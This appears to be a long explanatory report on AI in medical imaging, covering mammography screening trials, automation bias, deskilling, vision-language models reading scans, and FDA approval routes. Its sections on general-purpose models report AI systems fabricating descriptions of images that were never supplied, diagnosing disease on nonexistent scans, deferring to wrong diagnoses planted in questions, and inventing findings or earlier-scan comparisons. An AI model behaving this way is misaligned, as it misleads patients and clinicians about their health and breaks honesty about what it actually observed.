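The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they began. Low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. However, 33 of the extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round would help to settle the matter, because it should find fewer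 cancers in the AI group if AI mainly found them earlier.

### Limits of the trial

All the women lived in one part of Sweden, and the same 16 radiologists at one hospital, most of them highly experienced, read all the mammograms. They recalled about 2% of women, a low rate by international standards, so the effect on recalls could differ elsewhere.

The trial also used one make of mammography machine and one software version, Transpara 1.7.0. Its results may not carry over to other machines, since the Swiss study found very different scores on Siemens and Philips machines. A newer version of the software could be better or worse, and Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test updates on them. Those tests can measure changes in the scores, but not how radiologists would respond to them.

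The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity because Swedish clinics do not routinely record them. According to official statistics, up to 35% of the women eligible for screening have an immigrant background, so the trial probably included a varied group, but nobody can check whether AI worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

The trial also does not show which part of the system helped. Radiologists in the AI group had a score, marks on suspicious images and different worklists, and any of these could have changed what they found. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. More trust could help them find cancers when the software is right, but would make the software's mistakes more dangerous.

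A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Germany's PRAIM study

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed about 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI. An examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one of them used it.

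The software had two functions. It labelled the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this second function the safety net.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
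|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to use AI | Random assignment | The radiologists |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Radiologists per mammogram with AI | One or two | Two |
| Makes of mammography machine | One | Five |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 21 and 19 | 37 and 38 (adjusted) |
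| Share of the extra cancers that were in situ | 30% | about 60% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not reported |

PRAIM provides better evidence that the software can work with many machines and radiologists, but weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for comparing images. This put more of the suspicious mammograms in the group without AI.

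The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that the radiologists would use AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether the software had labelled the images as normal. They weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − *e* and each one in the other group by *e*, so the comparison depends mostly on examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

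Before this correction, the AI group had 8% more detected cancers per 1,000 women, and after it 17.6% more (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Eisemann and colleagues tested the method in simulations and got similar results with several alternatives, so the increase is probably real, though its size is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

The types of cancer found are also less reassuring than in MASAI. After the correction, radiologists found 1.4 in situ cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. Without follow-up data on interval cancers, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is useful early detection.

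Results also depend on how a programme uses AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across MASAI and these two studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

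### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

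| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram looked.

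The experiment may overstate how serious the problem is in practice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of the gap reflects the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS category does not always change what happens to the patient. The radiologists also knew that no woman's treatment depended on their answers.

In a later experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly suggested that mammograms were clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that a reassuring AI result can affect how radiologists search the image, so telling them to make up their own minds may not be enough.

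Researchers have tested a few ways to reduce the bias. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. In the cases where a fake AI system missed an abnormality, the radiologists missed it about 3% of the time without AI and 33% of the time with it. The figure fell to 21% when the system also outlined the areas it flagged as suspicious, perhaps because radiologists could see which areas it had and had not flagged. The test had only four such cases, so these percentages are rough, but the outlines did not remove the problem.

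RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the mammography experiment, describes other ideas from Dratsch, including showing the probability behind each suggestion, teaching radiologists how the system works and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could also have the opposite effect, because a doctor who expects a lawyer to find an ignored warning has a reason to agree with the AI. Bernstein's radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay on file than when they believed it would not.

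Screening programmes can also control when radiologists see the AI result. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists looked at the images before they saw any AI marks. But they could see a low score or a "normal" label from the start, so neither study used a similar delay to protect them from false reassurance. In MASAI, Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the risk score early because they expected it to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk images and more alert on high-risk ones.

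Radiologists often rejected the AI's warnings. They recalled only 39% of the women whom Transpara placed in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall nearly all. In PRAIM they rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts. Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. That is good evidence that radiologists did not blindly accept warnings, but it does not show whether low scores made them miss cancers. The interval cancer results suggest that any such effect was too small to outweigh the system's benefits.

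The effect of AI also varies from one radiologist to another. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays. Some did noticeably worse with AI than without it, and experience did not predict who would benefit. A hospital would therefore have to test its own radiologists with and without the software to find out which of them it helps.

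### Can doctors lose the skill?

A radiologist can correct the software only if they can still find cancers without it. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the two uses with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities.

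Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before the change and the three months after it. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer.

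| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for differences between patients. One explanation is that doctors had become used to waiting for the software to point out growths and searched less carefully without it.

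Other explanations are possible because the researchers did not compare these centres with similar ones that never introduced AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although AI usually increases detection. Something else may therefore have lowered the rate in the second period, whether or not the doctors had also lost some skill.

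Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although habits of attention could change that quickly. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and regularly test how well doctors at all centres perform without it. A study of breast screening would also need to follow radiologists for years.

Trainees risk never acquiring a skill or learning the machine's mistakes, which Beger and colleagues distinguish from losing a skill already acquired. MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years of experience to read alone. If other programmes adopt this rule while cutting the number of readings, they will need another way to give new radiologists enough practice.

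### When a human reader is a safeguard

Suppose 1,000 women have a visible cancer and the software misses 100 of them. A radiologist who finds 71% of those cancers would reduce the misses to 29. If a false all-clear from the software lowered that detection rate to 39%, as in the eye-tracking experiment, 61 would be missed. The radiologist would still catch some of the software's mistakes, but far fewer than a test of unaided reading would suggest. More cancers could be missed in practice, because those that software misses may also be hard for people to see.

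Human readers are the best protection against false alarms. A warning gives the radiologist a specific place to examine, and in both large studies radiologists dismissed many such warnings. Radiologists also work well alongside AI when each makes a judgement before seeing the other's. In PRAIM, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

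A human reader is a much weaker safeguard once the software has labelled an image as normal. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that label in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, a radiologist would read for about 84 hours per cancer found. People find it hard to stay alert when almost every image is clear, and the label gives them another reason to hurry.

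That low yield may mean that the software recognises normal mammograms so well that there is almost nothing left to find, in which case radiologists could spend their time better elsewhere. Or the label may cause them to overlook cancers that are there. Researchers could test this in MASAI by running Transpara on the stored mammograms from the standard group, which two radiologists read without seeing a score. If those pairs had found many more cancers in low-scoring women than the single radiologist who saw the score, the single reading would be a poor safeguard. A working programme could instead occasionally add mammograms with known cancers to the low-risk worklist and count how many its radiologists catch.

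## General-purpose models that read medical images

The software in the Swedish and German screening studies looks for one disease and returns scores, labels or marks. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can give it a brain scan and ask what is wrong. Some are general-purpose products, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and others have extra training on medical images. Patients increasingly send their own X-rays and MRI scans to the general-purpose products, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

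### How a scan becomes text

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, describe Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans that has three parts:

1. **Image encoder.** This network turns the scans into lists of numbers that represent visual features. One examination can contain hundreds of image slices, so the encoder combines information across slices and scans. The researchers first trained it to match scans with the reports that radiologists had written about them.
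2. **Connector.** This converts the encoder's numbers into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. **Language model.** This receives the converted images and the user's question, and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

For each token, the language model calculates a probability for every possible choice, given the question *Q*, the image *V* and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

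*p*(answer | *Q*, *V*) = *p*(*a*₁ | *Q*, *V*) × *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁, *Q*, *V*) × *p*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂, *Q*, *V*) × …

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the example answers more probable. Zhao and colleagues began with 740,000 examples, which GPT-5 models had written from radiologists' reports.

A conventional detector scores each finding on a fixed list, so a hospital can choose an operating threshold and measure sensitivity and specificity. Free-text reports usually have no such scores. If a report doesn't mention a collapsed lung, the reader can't tell whether the model gave it a very low probability or one just under 50%.

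Testers often have to convert a written report into a list of findings before they can score it. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which presents a model that writes reports on bone X-rays, used another language model to extract six findings from each report. The extracted labels matched radiologists' reading of the same text in 598 of 600 comparisons, but the method leaves the rest of the report unscored.

### Scores on difficult cases

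*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a set of difficult cases chosen to separate expert radiologists from beginners. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, GPT-5 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

The same Indian laboratory released a second version in mid-2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. Models must also state a confidence level and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct answer earns points according to the stated confidence, and a wrong one loses the same number. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and *c* points at stake, its expected score is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *c*(2*p* − 1), so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when *p* is above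 one half.

Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more cases. The open-weight and specialised medical models answered almost every case and were often wrong.

Lynch (2026), a dermatologist, tested two more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*. The models looked at photographs of 200 biopsied skin lesions and chose among six diagnoses for each. Both were right about 42% of the time. A small image network with a 2015 design, which Lynch had trained on 68,011 skin images, was right 62% of the time. GPT-6 Astra labelled 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were. Those 75 included 14 of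 the 30 melanomas, which are usually more dangerous.

The small network had an advantage because its training images came from the same international archive that released the test images. It might do worse on photographs from an unfamiliar clinic. Even so, the result shows that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its accuracy on a particular kind of medical image. Similarly, Neuro-VL has a small language model but beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points across 17 comparisons on brain scans.

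The general models' main weakness seems to be finding abnormalities. *ABRA* (2026) tested models that operate the software radiologists use to view scans. GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking lesions when the test supplied the correct findings, but only 0.03 when it had to find the lesions itself. The best model scored 0.25 without that help. General models had similar trouble placing boxes on bridge damage.

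### Taking the image away

Most of these scores come from tests that supply an image, but a correct answer does not prove that the model used it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

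The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and other medical images that did not exist, repeating each request 200 times. It reported disease more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose upload failed could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short description of a patient with one or more images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the images:

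| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 87 / 83 | 85 / 75 | 85 / 83 |
| NEJM | 81 / 68 | 80 / 65 | 81 / 67 |
| 175 NEJM questions that doctors judged to need the image | 66 / 38 | 67 / 37 | 62 / 38 |

Random guessing would score 20% on the last group. Without images, GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3% because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor would want it to.

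A model can do well from the text alone. The patient's age and symptoms may suggest the diagnosis, and some of the wrong options may be implausible. Many test questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Gu and colleagues found evidence that the answer options helped. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell from 38% to 20%. Its score with images rose from 66% to 91%, so the model was also getting useful information from the images.

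Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on questions from a chest X-ray test with the images removed. The model could not process images, yet it beat the leading image-reading models on new questions from the same test and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A developer could therefore use this test to claim that a system is better than radiologists even if it cannot read X-rays.

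Each model's score without images was typically 70% to 80% of its score with them. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On one medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 66% with them, a ratio of 67%. Guessing would score 20% on average, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to about 52%.

### Why training allows this

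*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that the usual training method does little to stop models from ignoring images. The language model has already learned from so much text that it can often predict the answer in a training example without the image, so a model that ignores images can have almost as low a training loss as one that uses them.

The paper measures a model's use of images by how much its answers change when another image, *V*′, replaces the original:

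*G* = average of KL( *p*(answer | *Q*, *V*) ‖ *p*(answer | *Q*, *V*′) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A model whose output never depends on the image has *G* = 0, however accurate it is. A model that does use the image can still be wrong, because it can rely on a shortcut such as a chest drain.

Gu and colleagues tried a similar swap on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that matched a wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They interpret this as evidence that the model relied on learned associations between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the images would have kept its original answers and got almost every question wrong after the swap, so GPT-5 must often have used the new image. Some of the replacement images may also have been harder to read.

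### When the question contradicts the scan

Doctors often request a scan because they suspect something, and that suspicion may influence a model's answer too much. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 320 brain examinations that radiologists had reported as normal and 246 that showed a tumour or a stroke. The table gives the percentage of answers that reported no significant disease on a normal scan, or that correctly identified the type or location of disease on an abnormal one.

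| Scan and wording | GPT-5.4 | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral question | 87.7 | 96.1 |
| Normal, question assumes disease | 64.1 | 95.6 |
| Normal, question assumes disease in a particular place | 51.4 | 97.3 |
| Abnormal, prompt gives the correct diagnosis | 99.6 | 95.1 |
| Abnormal, prompt gives a wrong diagnosis | 44.5 | 90.2 |
| Abnormal, prompt gives a wrong location | 57.7 | 91.5 |

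GPT-5.4 falsely reported significant disease on about one in eight normal scans when asked a neutral question, and on almost half when asked the most misleading one. Its near-perfect score when the prompt contained the right diagnosis is little evidence of its ability to read the scan.

Neuro-VL did much better, partly because its training included examples of correcting a false assumption. The same team designed both those examples and the test, so the model may be less resistant to other kinds of misleading requests. The result still suggests that training can reduce the problem.

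### Errors in drafted reports

**Invented findings** are the best-known error, but measured rates vary widely. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Harrison.ai, cites an evaluation in which rates ranged from 5.7% for one of the company's own models to 53.8% for another system. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test on chest X-rays, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both had rates of about 71%. The HalluCXR figures come from an automatic keyword search, so they depend heavily on how the search defines an error. A hospital can't compare two products by their published rates unless both rates come from the same test.

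Not every invented finding is dangerous. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports, and radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant. A real model might make more harmful errors. In HalluCXR, a separate AI model was used to grade the outputs, and it classed 36% to 80% of them, depending on the model tested, as containing an invention with direct clinical impact.

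**Omissions** can be harder to notice because the rest of the report may read well. In an exploratory check of 22 drafts in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), 15 (68%) missed a major finding. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated 68% of the drafts for normal chest X-rays as at least as good as the original report, but only 49% of those for abnormal ones. Radiologists omit findings too. In one example from *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), the original radiologist and two of the five models failed to report fluid around both lungs.

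Three of the 22 drafts (14%) gave **the wrong side or location**. The radiologists who reviewed unacceptable reports from MSK-LLaVA found one fracture placed on the wrong side, five missed fractures and four false ones. Wrong-side errors are rarer than missed findings but could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong limb.

**Invented comparisons with an earlier scan** appeared in 8 of the 22 drafts (36%). Radiologists often write phrases like "unchanged since the previous examination", so a model trained on their reports can learn to add them even when it has no earlier scan. Such an error could be especially harmful if it led a doctor to dismiss a new tumour as an old, stable one.

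General-purpose models can give **different answers to the same image** because many products choose each token partly at random. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also alter the answer. By contrast, the eye-screening system IDx-DR was highly consistent on repeat photographs. A test that runs each case only once can't measure how much a model's answers vary.

### Products entering practice in 2026

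In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, one of the first detectors for chest X-rays built on a foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) explains that it marks four categories of finding:

- nodules (small spots in the lung)
- consolidation (areas where fluid or other material has replaced the air)
- abnormalities in the centre of the chest and where the large vessels and airways enter the lungs
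- abnormalities in the space around the lungs, including collapsed lung

The underlying model learned from a broad range of chest X-rays, but the product reports a fixed list of findings. Testers can therefore measure its errors much as they would an older detector's.

Two other companies are developing systems that draft reports. Aidoc's First Read writes preliminary text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai's system also uses earlier scans and the patient's history, and a radiologist edits and approves every report. The FDA had granted First Read a breakthrough device designation by June 2026, and it gave Harrison.ai's system the same designation in November.

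This designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and priority in its review, but the company still needs authorisation before it can sell the device. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes the drafting system as for investigational use only, and notes that 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the others may still be in development.

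Harrison.ai reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In a separate internal test covering 14 findings, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. This is promising, but it does not show how many of those abnormalities radiologists would accept, or how many real ones they would overlook because the draft left them out. The mammography experiments on automation bias suggest that radiologists could overlook a substantial number.

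A 2025 independent evaluation tested an earlier Harrison.ai model on 117 cases. Participants rated its drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. A radiologist who had to rewrite a third of the drafts might save much less time than the pilot suggests.

### Broad coverage and the limits of testing

The main argument for general-purpose models is that a patient may have any of many conditions. A detector for collapsed lungs will not flag a tumour, and developers would need hundreds of separate detectors to cover everything a radiologist might report. A radiologist who has found the cause of a patient's pain may also stop looking for other problems.

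The best evidence that one model can cover many findings comes from *RADAR*, which reads abdominal CT scans. It learned from more than 400,000 examinations and their reports, without hand-labelled images, and covers 146 findings. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), gives an average area under the ROC curve of 0.913 on nearly 40,000 examinations. On 300 patients, the model did better than 23 of 26 radiologists. With its help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 31% less time on each case.

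Checking for more findings also creates more chances for a false call. If a model checks for 146 findings with a specificity of 99% for each, and its errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 77% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁶) of getting at least one false call. Most healthy patients' scans would then need a second look, despite the high specificity for each finding. A useful evaluation therefore has to count false calls per patient as well as per finding.

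A long list of findings can still be tested. If a model catches all of 30 cases of a disease, its true miss rate is probably below about 10%, because the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Testing 146 findings this way would take about 4,400 positive cases, although cases of the rarest diseases would be hard to find. Free text has no fixed list to test, because a report can combine any finding with any location, severity or comparison, and the user can word the request in any number of ways. *ClinEdge* (2026) identified 18 recurring types of failure in seven commercial systems from only 32 difficult cases.

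Radiologists also write free text, and hospitals rely on their training, examinations and checks on samples of their work rather than testing them on every possible sentence. Hospitals could also check a random sample of AI drafts to estimate how often serious errors occur. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 drafts with no serious errors, and they might have to repeat the check after each major update. Examinations are less informative for models because a model may pass without using the images, whereas a radiologist who passes has almost certainly looked at them.

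However, a model can cover many findings without writing free text. The researchers scored RADAR on a fixed list, and DeepHealth built its four-category detector on a broadly trained model. A hospital that mainly wants to miss fewer findings could use a model that checks for a long list of them, with a measured error rate for each, and leave the writing to radiologists. It would still need to test the model on its own scans. In *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) describe the gains from foundation models so far as "modest, task-dependent and inconsistent across institutions". Drafting reports could save radiologists more time, but somebody would have to check each sentence the model writes against the scan.

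## How medical imaging software is approved in the United States and Europe

In most cases, a company needs an outside review before it can sell software that diagnoses disease from images. The FDA does the reviews in the United States, and organisations called notified bodies do most of the reviews in the European Union. EU lawmakers have recently added a second set of rules for AI.

### Three routes to the American market

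The FDA sorts medical devices, including software, into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). A company's route to market depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law on medical devices, is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective. Companies usually don't need a new clinical trial. For image-reading software, they typically test the program on stored images with known diagnoses, and some also compare how well doctors read with and without it.
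- **De Novo classification** is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA usually sets "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of that type. The eye-screening system IDx-DR took this route, supported by its clinical trial.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The company must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often means running new trials.

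Special controls depend on a device's risks. In November 2026, the FDA published special controls for software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera. They cover risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

The FDA last updated its public list of AI devices on September 4, 2026, as FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) records. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 are in radiology:

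| Route | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo classification | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is incomplete because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA plans to find ways to label devices that contain foundation models. Without such labels, even experts disagree about what it has authorised. Mesko reports that no device on the market uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names UpDoc, a device cleared by the FDA in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision.

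The 510(k) route saves companies from repeating expensive trials for each new version of a familiar tool, but small losses in performance can add up. Suppose a company shows only that its program's sensitivity is no more than 3 percentage points below the predicate's, and the next company uses that program as its predicate. After five such steps, sensitivity could fall by 15 points. A comparison with the latest predicate would not reveal this decline, but FDA reviewers can prevent it by also checking absolute performance.

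Some imaging software may not need clearance in future. In September 2026, the FDA published a notice about exempting radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, or 510(k) submission. Developers need to check the notice's terms, because an exempt device can go on sale without this review.

### How much testing cleared devices have had

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviews the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 devices, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past. The summaries reported no multi-site testing for 93 devices, and only 17 mentioned results for demographic groups. Such limited testing can miss a model's reliance on shortcuts, which has been found in some chest X-ray models.

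More recent work looked for evidence outside the summaries. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
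| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Test of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few results for subgroups. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the reliance on predicates and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals. FDA clearance also often allows companies to sell the software in poorer countries, where it may not have been tested on local patients.

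These figures probably understate how much testing companies have done. The FDA says its public summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, and a search can miss a trial that doesn't name the product. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. A program that measures the size of an organ mainly has to measure it correctly. But testing a cancer detector on stored images doesn't show how radiologists respond to it. Measuring that can take a trial as large as MASAI, which few companies could afford for each product.

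Recalls provide some evidence of what happens after authorisation. A recall can mean correcting a device, for example with a software fix, or removing it from use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalled devices were less likely to have had clinical testing.

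That pattern fits the idea that more testing before sale would catch some faults, but doesn't prove it, because devices with and without clinical testing differ in other ways. A low recall rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a company can recall a device only for a problem someone has noticed.

### Approving updates in advance

Developers can retrain a model within days, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. To avoid this, a company can write a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

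The FDA suggested such plans in a 2019 discussion paper, according to Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The first plan appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024.

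Suppose a company sells a program that helps radiologists read mammograms from one make of machine and wants to support a second. The Swiss study of mammography machines shows that the company can't assume the program will work equally well on both. The company's plan could name the new machine, describe the images it will use for retraining and set a pass mark. It might require a test on 200 cancers not used to develop the model, with the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity above 85%, and a similar test of specificity. If the retrained model found 185 of the cancers (92.5%), the interval's lower bound would be about 88% and the model would pass this test. If it found 175 (87.5%), the lower bound would be about 82% and the company could not release the update.

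Suppose the company wants the same program to clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. The plan would not cover this, even if the model's weights stayed the same, because the intended use would change from assisting a radiologist to replacing one. The FDA would need new evidence about missed cancers, since no one would check the images afterwards.

A good plan should limit how often a company can reuse its test images. If the company keeps retraining its model and tests each version on the same 200 cancers, a poor version may eventually pass by luck. With a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass each time, 20 independent attempts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The real figure would be lower because successive versions of a model are not fully independent.

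### Guidance on the whole product life cycle

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from design and data collection through maintenance after sale, and on what companies should include in an application. Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked the FDA to align the draft with its other guidance. Industry critics also said the draft focused on complex AI and did not address simpler systems, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

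The document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA put it on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 but moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA aims to finish it by the end of September 2027. Until then, companies can use the draft to prepare applications, but its recommendations may change.

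### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

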